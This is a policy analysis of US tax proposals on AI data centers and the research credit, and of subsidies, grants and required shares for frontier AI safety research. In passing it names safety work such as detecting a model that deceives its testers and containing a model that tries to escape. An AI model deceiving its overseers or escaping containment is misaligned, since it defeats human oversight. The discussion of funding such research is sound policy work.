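Several members of Congress want to withdraw tax breaks from AI data centers, but nobody appears to have introduced a bill that singles out frontier AI research. The main proposals of summer 2026 targeted equipment write-offs, not the research credit. The credit entered the debate in October, when Wyden added it to a draft bill.

### Warner's bill and what it would raise

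Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), would deny bonus depreciation for "any property used in an AI data center", whoever owns it. To qualify as an AI data center, a center must meet the 20 percent test for AI use and contain at least one graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip. The bill exempts buildings with a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a private rating system for environmental design. Centers that draw 25 megawatts or more would also have to report their water and electricity use every year.

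The bill would add AI data centers to the short list of exclusions from bonus depreciation without giving them anything in return. Regulated utilities and some vehicle dealers, which are already excluded, get a more generous deduction for interest in exchange.

Owners could still deduct the full cost of their chips, but more slowly. For $100 of chips, a company would deduct $20 in the first year instead of $100, so it would pay $16.80 more tax that year and $16.80 less over the next five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the delay costs the company about $3.10, compared with $7.90 for losing the research credit on the same amount.

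This is why the bill would raise little in the long run. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, about $26 billion of it in the first four years. From 2034 it would lose money, because the postponed deductions that companies claim would exceed the new ones they are denied. If the calculation allows for a slightly smaller economy, the ten-year total falls to $18.2 billion.

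The Tax Foundation estimates that the bill would raise between $17.5 billion and $46.6 billion, depending on how many centers pass the 20 percent test and how many get certified. All three of its scenarios imply about $144 billion of otherwise eligible investment in 2027. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone expect more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026. That total includes buildings, projects abroad and other spending that the bill would not affect, but the gap is large enough that the bill might raise more in its early years than in the highest scenario.

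### How the research credit became a target

Wyden's August white paper would deny new data centers bonus depreciation and two tax breaks for real estate investors. It would also impose an excise tax on operators' sales at a "low single-digit rate". The Democratic staff did not name the research credit, but they wrote that other incentives might also be unnecessary.

The consumer group Public Citizen suggested adding it on August 31, in *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026). The reports about Meta's "pilot models" came a month later. On October 23, Wyden released draft legislation that would also remove research credits for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further in *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax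 Incentives and Subsidies*, calling for an end to all federal tax subsidies for data center infrastructure.

The committee's announcement doesn't define "research credits for data centers," and the effect on frontier labs depends on the definition. A narrow rule would stop companies from counting chips and building materials as research supplies, which would affect Meta most. A broad rule could exclude all experiments run in a data center, which account for most of a frontier lab's research spending.

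A narrow rule might also recover less money than headlines suggest. *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes the $6.6 billion to AI data centers, but that figure matches Meta's entire research credit for 2023 to 2025, which would include the credit for its engineers' pay.

Other members of Congress have proposed new taxes. Leddy describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas to charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and one by Representative Greg Casar to tax AI use at a rate tied to unemployment. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wants a federal tax equal to the state and local tax breaks a data center gets (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). None of these taxes would depend on how dangerous a model is.

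### Four ways to write an exclusion

Congress has already excluded research in the social sciences, arts and humanities from the research credit. Software that a company writes for its own administration, such as a payroll system, qualifies only if it passes a stricter test of innovation, as Compute Law Blog explains. These rules are a precedent for excluding a field, but not for excluding one because it might harm people.

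To compare possible rules, this example uses a hypothetical lab that spends $10 billion a year on research, with $2 billion going to researchers' pay and $8 billion to rented computing, including $1 billion for final training runs. It assumes that the Treasury has granted OpenAI's request, so all $10 billion qualifies. At 10 percent, the lab's credit is $1 billion, or $790 million after accounting for the smaller deduction.

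**Company size.** Congress could deny the credit to companies above a certain size. It already applies a size test to startups that set the credit against payroll tax. According to the Congressional Research Service, their receipts can be no more than $5 million a year, and they can use at most $500,000 of credit. To exclude very large companies, Congress could borrow either of two thresholds from a special rule for the excise tax in Wyden's white paper, which are $25 billion of data center assets or $2 billion a year of spending on data center services.

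The second threshold would cost the imaginary lab its whole credit, including the part for safety research. It would also end support for Alphabet's work on driverless cars, unless the rule were limited to AI. It wouldn't cover a newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply, and it would discourage a smaller lab from crossing it. A lab with $1.95 billion of computing and $500 million of pay would get a $245 million credit, and would lose all of it by renting another $50 million of computing. Reducing the credit gradually would avoid this. A lab couldn't avoid the rule by splitting into two companies, because the law treats companies under common control as one when calculating the credit.

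Frontier AI can be defined by the amount of computing used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. As chips improve, the same threshold will cover cheaper and less advanced models.

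If only the training runs above the threshold lost the credit, the lab would keep at least $900 million of its $1 billion, because most research computing goes to smaller experiments. The rule would also not cover a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, and labs would look for ways to improve models without doing anything that counted as a training run. Congress could close these gaps by excluding all research by any developer that had ever exceeded the threshold, but the developer would then lose the credit for its other research too.

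**Type of cost.** A rule that excluded computing but not pay would leave the lab with $200 million and would be fairly easy to check from invoices. But the lab could hire an outside firm to run its experiments instead of renting the chips itself. Because 65 percent of most payments to contractors qualifies, $8 billion of such contracts would earn $520 million. The rule would therefore have to cover contractors' computing too. It would also hurt drug companies that rent computers unless Congress limited it to AI, which would again raise the problem of defining AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether running a search engine counts as AI if the results later help train a model.

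Congress could cap each company's credit at, for example, $200 million a year. This would not require a definition of AI, but the cap would apply to a company's medical research as well as its AI research. The government would also still pay each large lab up to $200 million a year for work it would almost certainly do anyway.

The cap and the computing rule cost the government the same in this example, but they have different effects on the lab's next decision:

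| Rule | Credit the lab keeps | Credit on another $100 of pay | Credit on another $100 of computing for small experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | $1 billion | $10 | $10 |
| Size limit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Large training runs excluded | $900 million | $10 | $10 |
| All computing excluded | $200 million | $10 | $0 |
| $200 million cap | $200 million | $0 | $0 |

Excluding computing seems the most practical of the four rules, partly because it is close to how most people understood the law before Meta's claims. It targets the fastest-growing cost while still supporting researchers, who take what they learn to other employers. Its main flaw is that safety research can also need a lot of computing. None of the four rules distinguishes safety research from capability research.

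An exclusion might delay frontier research by more than a few weeks if labs respond to tax incentives as strongly as other companies do. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit raises research spending by 8.6 to 34.3 percent, depending on which studies of companies' responses are used. If research spending doubles every year, losing that increase would delay research by six weeks to five months. The top of that range seems implausible for labs that can't get all the chips they want.

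### Conditions, and the precedents for them

Congress could instead keep the credit for developers that meet safety requirements. It could require them to publish a safety framework, which describes the tests a lab runs and the results that would lead it to withhold a model. It could also require them to pass an outside audit or report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires safety frameworks and incident reports, so adding those two conditions to the federal credit would change little for labs that already comply with that law.

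The tax credit for clean power is the most useful precedent for attaching conditions. Data center owners can claim it for power plants on their own sites, according to Compute Law Blog's *Investment tax credits for clean energy at AI data centers*. The basic rate is 6 percent of the investment, but it rises to 30 percent if the project meets rules on wages and apprenticeships. For a $100 million project, complying is worth $24 million. A company that underpaid its workers can usually keep the higher rate by paying them the difference, with interest and a penalty.

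Good public evidence on how many projects comply is hard to find, but the reward is large enough that most big ones probably do. The credit for chip factories is also conditional, and a company generally has to repay it if it substantially expands chipmaking in China within ten years. Officials can check compliance in both cases from payrolls or construction plans, whereas deciding if a lab has tested a model properly is much more a matter of judgment.

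Warner's exception for certified buildings is also a condition, and Senator Warner's office (2026) describes it as one. Certification would be worth about $157 million to the owner of a center with $5 billion of equipment. Many owners could probably get certified for less, so the Tax Foundation's central assumption that only 10 percent of centers will be certified looks low. The bill would raise less revenue as more centers are certified. A certified building can still use an enormous amount of electricity.

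Over a few months, legislators in 14 states also proposed at least 27 bills to end data center tax breaks or tie them to standards for energy, water or construction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026). Inspectors can also measure compliance with these standards.

### Whether the White House Accord could supply a standard

A safety condition needs a standard that a company can pass or fail, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence may eventually provide one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

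Congress can't yet make audits a condition of the subsidy, because the auditors will start work before the standards exist. Even once the standards exist, an audit of internal controls may show only that a lab follows its own procedures, not that the procedures are good enough. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Meta's financial auditor approved the company's "pilot models", which is a discouraging example.

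Tying the credit to the accord would give the companies some financial incentive to comply, but also a reason to lobby for weak standards. Congress would have to decide how to treat developers outside the accord, such as Amazon. A credit that required only hiring auditors would mostly reward the six companies for doing what they have already promised to do.

### Would a lab delay a release to keep its credit?

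A lab will meet a condition if meeting it costs less than the credit is worth. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents cost a large lab very little, so it would almost certainly comply, though it might write a vaguer framework or interpret "incident" narrowly. An audit that can delay a release is much more expensive.

Suppose the imaginary lab has one major release this year, and each month of delay costs it $1 billion in profit. Its credit is worth $790 million, so it will wait up to about 24 days for an audit. If the auditor wants two months, the lab will give up the credit and release the model. If it has four releases a year and the audit delays each of them, it will wait only about six days for each. The condition would therefore get the lab to accept routine checks, but not a long delay to fix a problem the auditor finds.

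A lab with losses has even less to forfeit. If it expects to use the credit in ten years, the $790 million is worth about $305 million today. If it also thinks it has only an even chance of ever using the credit, the value falls to about $150 million, and the lab would wait less than five days. Such a lab may also be under the most pressure to release, because it needs revenue and new investors.

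Meta claimed $3.9 billion of research credits for 2025, so it would have much more to lose if companies that failed a safety audit lost the whole credit. But the penalty would then depend on how much other research a company does and how profitable it is, and neither has much to do with how dangerous its models are.

Lawmakers can set a direct fine as high as they think necessary, whereas a lab can never forfeit more than its credit. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill that would require developers to register frontier models and let the National Security Agency (NSA) test them. A developer that denied access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a year, well below the value of the credit to a profitable lab, so Congress would need much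 larger fines to change such a lab's behavior.

### Who would check

The IRS is poorly equipped to judge AI safety. Its rule on rented computers dates from 1989, and according to The Tax Adviser, the June 2025 edition of the IRS's guide for auditing the credit only repeats the statute on them. The agency also works slowly. It can still examine Meta's returns for 2020, so a lab that broke a safety condition in 2027 might not lose its credit until the 2030s. Tax returns are confidential, so the public might never find out.

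Other agencies could do the technical work for the IRS. Warner's bill would let the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency choose an alternative to LEED, and the IRS would only have to check for a certificate. A safety condition could work the same way. The bill that King & Spalding describes would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology keep a public registry of frontier models, so the IRS would not have to decide which models are at the frontier.

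Rules about ownership and size would still create work for tax officials. A large company can finance a data center, guarantee its debts and rent all of it without owning it. Wyden's staff propose applying the rules despite such arrangements, and estimating an operator's sales from its costs when the operator uses the computing itself. Public Citizen worries that companies would expand old buildings to avoid rules that apply only to new ones. The AI industry can afford good tax lawyers, so simple rules would be very useful, even if they are less precisely targeted.

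### Moving abroad

Tax law gives companies less reason to move data centers overseas than Lautz and colleagues suggest. An American company generally can't use bonus depreciation for chips in a foreign data center either. At a 10 percent discount rate, the deduction for $100 of chips would be worth about $17.90 in the United States under Warner's bill and about $16.70 abroad. Foreign taxes, electricity prices and permits probably matter more than this difference.

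A company that moves $100 of frontier AI research abroad now loses $17.70 in tax benefits. It would still lose $9.80 if Congress excluded frontier AI from the R&D tax credit. A foreign government could offer a subsidy larger than that remaining loss, and it would need to offer less than it would have to today.

Wyden's excise tax is a greater risk because it applies to sales, not profit. A 4 percent tax would take 40 percent of the profit of an operator that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of sales, while an operator that keeps 2 cents would owe twice its profit. The white paper proposes taxing data centers in space that serve American customers, but leaves those in other countries for "further consideration".

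### Prospects in the next Congress

Warner's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and has had no hearings, according to PolicySoup's *Exempt AI data centers from bonus depreciation*. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so Warner would have to reintroduce it. But Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Wyden is in line to chair the committee. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

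Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax changes by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids a filibuster in the Senate. An exclusion or a cap fits this process well, but a safety condition is harder to fit because senators can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Still, Democrats used reconciliation to pass the wage conditions for clean power in 2022, so a condition that changed the rate of the credit might survive.

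President Trump would also have to sign the bill, and he signed the 2025 law that restored the full write-offs for research and equipment. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Some Republicans dislike subsidies for data centers, as Moreno's plan shows, but the parties don't agree on what to do. Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The real estate industry is also resisting Wyden's changes, which Roundtable Weekly, an industry newsletter, calls "discriminatory tax penalties".

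A broad exclusion looks unlikely before 2029, unless it is part of a larger deal. A narrow rule against claiming the research credit for data center chips has a better chance, since members of both parties have questioned Meta's claims. The administration could also decide much of this without Congress. If the IRS rejects the "pilot model" argument and the Treasury turns down OpenAI's request, most frontier computing will remain ineligible for the credit.

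## Proposals to redirect support to safety research

The research credit pays the same rate for AI safety research as for capability research. An advocacy group and two law professors have proposed paying more for safety research. Their plans mostly add a new subsidy and leave existing support for capability research in place.

### Who gains from safety research

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists high upfront costs and "considerable spillovers" among the reasons frontier labs do too little safety research. Suppose a lab finds and publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers. Rivals can use the method for almost nothing, and the public is safer whichever lab uses it, so the lab that paid for all the research gets only a small part of the benefit.

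In the economic test, safety research can have a large *b* and a small *h*. If $10 billion of safety research removes the 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe from the break-even example, it brings outsiders $3.40 of benefit per dollar, equal to the harm from adding that risk.

Some safety work pays for itself, because businesses don't want to buy a chatbot that gives their clients bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses. A business whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals, so the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. The developer may spend too little, because it shares the gains with its customers.

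For example, suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save those businesses $16 million. If bargaining splits the savings evenly, the developer can raise its fees by only $8 million, so it wouldn't do the training. A 25 percent credit would cut its cost to $7.5 million, and it would go ahead. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the developer's share of the benefit is probably much smaller.

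Labs seem to spend little on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) write in *Racing to Safety* that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. If the rest was all capability research, that research used about 16 times as much computing as safety did. A low share doesn't prove that labs spend too little, since safety research might need less computing, but it is what one would expect if most of the benefit of safety research goes to others.

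### A 25 percent credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from March 2025, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Eight areas would qualify:

- governance, such as methods of managing risk
- security against attacks and unauthorized access
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
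- alignment with human values
- transparency, including ways to interpret what a model is doing
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI

To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

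Suppose a lab's safety spending rises from $100 million to $150 million. A 25 percent credit is worth $37.5 million if it applies to the whole amount, but $12.5 million if it applies only to the increase. The memo is ambiguous, but the group's explainer points to the whole amount. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives an example in which a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending receives a $10 million credit. On this reading, a lab must increase its spending each year to qualify, and the credit is then calculated on all its qualifying spending.

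Haykel confusingly describes the $10 million as income that the developer could exempt from tax, which would save only $2.1 million at a 21 percent rate. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short forum post, suggests a different break, in which companies deduct an extra 50 percent of their safety costs. This would save $4.2 million on $40 million of spending, though the post expresses doubt that the idea is promising.

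A credit on the whole amount creates an odd threshold. A lab that spent $100 million last year would get nothing for spending the same amount this year, but $25 million for spending one dollar more. Frontier labs' budgets grow so fast that most would qualify anyway and collect 25 cents for each dollar they already planned to spend. The threshold could also discourage large one-off projects, because a lab that spends $150 million this year and needs only $120 million next year would lose next year's $30 million credit.

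A credit on only the annual increase in a lab's safety research spending would cost far less than a credit on all of it, but it would hardly encourage more research. With a 25 percent credit, an extra dollar spent this year earns the lab 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 10 percent discount rate, the lab gains about 2 cents. Congress could limit the cost and preserve the incentive for a few years by fixing the baseline at, say, each lab's 2025 spending.

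Axios reported that the group asked Republicans to put the credit in the 2025 budget bill. The law that President Trump signed that July restored full deductions for research in general (McCarty, 2025, *Massive budget reconciliation bill restores deductibility of R&D expenses*), but it did not create a safety credit. Congress does not appear to have taken up the idea since.

### Credits for users and repayment after failures

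Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want Congress to "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". They propose combining a credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy safe AI products. Developers whose systems prove unsafe would have to pay back tax benefits, and the government would spend that money on public research on AI safety.

The tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes a 2025 draft in more detail. Qualifying costs would include training staff in secure design, testing models against attacks, alignment research, and work on interpreting models' decisions. Customers would get their credit for products that meet standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft also included escalating tax penalties for developers that broke safety rules, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The published article's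 abstract mentions repayment of tax benefits but not these penalties.

Repayment is a weak deterrent if it covers only the safety credit. A lab that claimed $150 million a year for safety research would owe several years of credits after a serious failure, while a careless lab that never claimed the credit would owe nothing. Making labs repay the general research credit too would fix much of this. Repayments would still be an unreliable way to fund public research, since they would arrive only after a failure.

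*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, April 2026) includes the research credit in a larger package of rewards. A customer credit might refund 10 percent of what people and businesses pay for certified AI services. An "AI Safety Charter" would give developers with good safety records priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. Patents would let the inventor of a safety method collect modest royalties from everyone who used it. A presidential medal would go to about three organizations a year, and a public leaderboard would show which labs solved safety problems first.

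The customer credit looks like the worst value of these. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so refunding 10 percent would cost about $3.3 billion a year if all its customers qualified. A 25 percent credit on its safety computing would cost roughly $160 million, assuming safety takes 6 percent of its research computing all year. Most of the refund would go to customers who would have bought the service anyway. If every leading model were certified, the credit would just subsidize AI use.

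The medal and leaderboard would be very cheap. Arbel cites an estimate that the Baldrige award, a government prize for quality management that carries no cash, produced $820 of benefit for each $1 of cost. Most of the benefit came from improvements companies made while competing for the award. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about half their industries' averages, but safer workplaces are presumably more likely to join.

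Arbel argued that rewards were more realistic than mandates because regulation had little support in Washington. That was reasonable in April, but it is less convincing after the White House accord and the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Nobody appears to have introduced the package as a bill.

### What the orphan drug credit shows

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent additional money on. This is a good answer to critics who say that rich AI labs don't need help.

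Regulators approved about two drugs a year for rare diseases before the act and have approved hundreds since, according to *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*. Companies' interest also kept growing. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* reports that the number of drugs with official orphan status nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010.

It is hard to know how much of this growth came from the tax credit, because the act also gave companies a seven-year exclusive right to sell an approved drug for its rare disease, which can be worth far more than a credit. *Orphans in the Market* suggests that the credit was not enough by itself. The credit initially covered half the cost of clinical trials, yet most drug companies remained reluctant to invest. In the mid-1980s Congress clarified which diseases counted as rare and extended the exclusive sales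 period to drugs that already had patents.

The original orphan drug credit, which Congress halved to 25 percent in 2017, was also more generous than the one proposed for AI safety. Together with the ordinary deduction, it cut the cost of trials by about 70 percent, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*. A 25 percent safety credit and the deduction would together cut the cost of safety research by about 41 percent, and 21 points of that come from the deduction labs already get.

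Australian evidence gives a rough idea of what a tax break for clinical trials can do without exclusive sales rights. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* reports that companies receiving an Australian tax break spent an extra $1.67 million for every $10 million they had planned to spend, a response the review describes as high.

Drug companies have also qualified with products that were never neglected. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, but a drug that treats it may also treat a common disease. Humira, for example, was already on sale for rheumatoid arthritis when its maker obtained orphan status for using it in juvenile arthritis. Testing such a drug in children is still useful new research.

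The Food and Drug Administration can estimate how many patients have a disease and ask for evidence that a drug might help them, but no agency can yet apply a comparably definite test to AI safety research.

### Relabeling ordinary research

Some of the eight areas covered by the 25 percent credit overlap heavily with ordinary product development. A lab that studies how people work with AI may mainly be designing a better product, and stronger security also protects the lab's trade secrets. Arbel acknowledges that more capable models often score better even on safety tests, so a lab can raise its scores without any work aimed at safety.

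Labs also lack the records a credit would need. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload. Its 6 percent estimate relied on staff labeling one week's work as best they could.

Arbel replies that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no sense, because labs already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities and would be risking their reputations. But a lab can keep doing the same research and describe more of it as safety work on its tax return, which doesn't require an elaborate scheme.

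Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, 6 percent of it on safety, and each 1 percent fall in cost raises its safety research by 1 percent, a stronger response than Australia's tax break produced. A 25 percent credit for safety research would then increase that research from $600 million to $750 million and cost the government $187.5 million. If the lab also relabeled $1 billion of other research as safety research, the government would pay $437.5 million for the same $150 million of new safety work.

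Even then, the credit might be worthwhile. If each dollar of tax again costs the rest of the economy 25 cents, and the private losses on the added projects are subtracted, the credit pays off without relabeling when each new dollar of safety research brings outsiders at least 44 cents of benefit. With relabeling, the threshold is 85 cents. Jones's figure of about $3 for the first dollar of safety spending, at a 1 percent risk of extinction, is above both thresholds, but the 30 cents at a 0.1 percent risk is below them.

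Relabeling does more damage if it leads labs to do more capability research. If a lab expects to claim the safety credit on its next capability project too, that project also becomes 25 percent cheaper. If labs respond to this as they do to the credit for safety research, the $1 billion of relabeled work would grow by $250 million, and the credit would produce more new capability research than safety research.

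Requiring labs to publish lets outsiders judge the work, which Haykel counts as an advantage. But readers of a paper can't easily tell whether the research cost $1 million or $100 million. Narotzki reports that the 2025 draft favored starting with broad categories of spending that officials could verify, then refining them. A narrow list seems safer, even if it misses some good work. Testing models for deception, or finding ways to contain a model that tries to escape, probably has less commercial value than work on fairness or human-AI collaboration, so labs would have fewer existing projects to relabel as safety research.

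### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Even honestly labeled safety research can also make AI more powerful. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Tsoy counts this as a safety investment, since it can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The same method also taught chatbots to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for.

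Whether to subsidize safety research that also advances capabilities depends on how much it does of each. Suppose a dollar of capability research does outsiders $1 more harm than good, and a dollar of safety research reduces danger by an amount worth $3 to them. If the safety research also advances capabilities as much as 50 cents of capability research would, its net benefit to outsiders is $2.50. But if the reduction in danger is worth only 30 cents, the safety research does them 20 cents more harm than good.

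Gan tested how much this uncertainty matters to a regulator who must decide how a lab divides its computing before knowing how well safety research works. When safety work had no effect on capabilities, the regulator's choice brought the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest among the options tested. When safety work also advanced capabilities, the gap was as large as 5.9 points. The regulator had set aside too little for safety, because safety work that advances capabilities delays progress less and so harms customers less. The results suggest that finding out which safety work speeds up capabilities would be especially useful, but the model assumes a regulator who wants AI development to finish nearly on time. Someone who prefers slower progress would see the speedup as a drawback.

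### Labs without taxable profit

Labs that owe no tax could not use a new credit right away, which is also a problem with the existing one. A 25 percent credit that a lab has to wait ten years to use is worth less than a 10 percent credit it can use today.

Haykel suggests letting such developers receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company. Cash refunds are easier to defend for safety research than for all research, because the amounts are much smaller. The imaginary lab above would receive less than $200 million a year if it labeled its work honestly. But refunds would make false claims more attractive to labs with losses, because those labs would get the money immediately.

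Jake Taylor's Belfer Center policy brief, *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development*, proposes letting small companies save their credits, borrow against them and pass them on to a buyer. It suggests limiting this to companies with, for example, fewer than 50 employees. That might help a startup that tests other companies' models, but it would not help a frontier lab.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

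A government could also try to promote safety by making computing cheaper, leaving labs to decide how to use it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this can backfire. In their model, labs race for a prize and divide their computing between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × (computing for performance)^*β*

*s* = *A* × (computing for safety)^*α* / *p*^*θ*

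Here *s* is the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, and *A* and *B* measure how productive its research is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how much extra computing helps safety and performance. The key quantity is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If a lab doubles both kinds of computing, *s* is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1. The doubling improves the odds to about 10.7 to 1 if *θ* is 0.5, but worsens them to about 7.6 to 1 if *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that when the labs are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. They reached this and their other results by solving many numerical cases, not by a general proof.

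Subsidizing computing for only one lab can also backfire. A modest subsidy may lead its rivals to cut corners on safety to keep up. A very large one makes the outcome safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored lab can afford to spend heavily on safety. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize for winning having a fixed value. If better performance is valuable in itself, the favored lab has a reason to keep improving performance.

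In the model, government support for the more careful lab works best when the other lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one lab is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes the outcome less safe. Subsidizing the less careful lab can even be better, because that lab is then under less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

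When the general research credit covers rented computing, it resembles the computing subsidies that Jensen and colleagues modeled, since labs can spend the savings on anything. Jensen and colleagues didn't model a credit limited to computing for safety research. Such a credit should work better because it doesn't directly make performance cheaper, but this advantage shrinks as labs relabel more capability work as safety research.

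### Where the extra safety computing would come from

When chips are scarce, a lab can do more safety research only by taking computing from customers or from capability research. In a study of computing, Gan compares these two options. In the starting scenario, a lab uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. As in Gan's model of racing labs, the scenario includes a dangerous period of AI development that lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

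Moving computing from capability research to safety research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking the computing from customers instead leaves the timetable unchanged. A unit taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers. Whether that justifies the delay depends on what happens to the research chips once development is complete. If they can all serve customers immediately, delay is a large loss and the computing should come from customers, whereas capability research is the better source if none of them can.

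The answer also depends on how much computing the lab already devotes to research. If research takes more than 64 percent, Gan finds that the computing should come from research in either case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research rather than ration its customers further. That seems plausible, but the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share might be below 64 percent.

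In the model, raising safety's share of computing from 5 to about 15 percent by diverting computing from customer services lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of services. The best early schedule devotes over a third of all computing to safety at first and returns to 5 percent halfway through.

This result counts against requiring safety spending to rise every year. A lab that does a lot of safety work at the start sets a high baseline and may lose its credit the next year. A tax credit also lets the lab choose which computing to give up, and the lab will base that choice on its own profit, not the danger to the public.

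### Grants, prizes and required shares

Grants give the government more control than a credit, because officials or expert reviewers choose the projects. A lab can't claim a grant by relabeling work it has already done. Grants can also go to universities and independent groups, which have less reason to keep their findings secret. In the example without relabeling, the credit costs the government $187.5 million and produces $150 million of new research. The government could instead spend the full $187.5 million on research directly.

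But outside researchers often lack access to the most advanced models, and they may compete with the labs for the same few experts. The Belfer Center brief cites a Dutch study in which about a quarter of a research tax incentive went to higher wages, and a sudden rise in grants could have a similar effect. Grants also depend on annual budgets, while a tax credit continues without yearly approval. The Orphan Drug Act authorized grants for clinical trials, but the Reagan administration failed to provide the money in 1983 and 1984.

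As a compromise, Taylor's brief proposes that agencies choose research areas of public value and that companies working with them be able to claim a credit for their research staff. For AI safety, an agency could approve projects before a lab claimed the credit, which would make it harder to relabel other work as safety research. A credit limited to staff would not cover the computing that many safety experiments need, though an agency could allow those costs separately.

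A cash prize pays only for success, so a lab gains nothing by inflating its costs. Prizes work well when everyone can recognize a solution. A government could offer one for catching flaws deliberately planted in a set of models, for example, but it would be hard to offer one for proving that a future system will never deceive its users. Arbel argues that labs can't reliably fake their way to the top of a public leaderboard. But if the tests track general capability, as Arbel says many do, the most capable model might win without being the safest.

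A government could instead require labs to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third, to cover safety and ethical use. The difference in scale is large for the imaginary lab:

| Measure | Cost to the government | New safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent credit, honest labeling | $187.5 million | $150 million |
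| 25 percent credit, $1 billion relabeled | $437.5 million | $150 million |
| Grants with the same budget as the first credit | $187.5 million | Up to $187.5 million |
| Required share of one-third | Little beyond enforcement | Up to $2.7 billion |

The credit would raise the lab's safety share from 6 percent to about 7.5 percent, so it can't do much to correct an imbalance as large as the one Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe. A required share could correct much more of it, and would apply equally to labs with losses. But it would make labs more tempted to relabel capability research as safety research. Relabeling a dollar of research earns the lab 25 cents under the credit, whereas under a required share it can save the lab from moving a whole dollar to safety.

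Voluntary promises have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. Arbel writes that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year.

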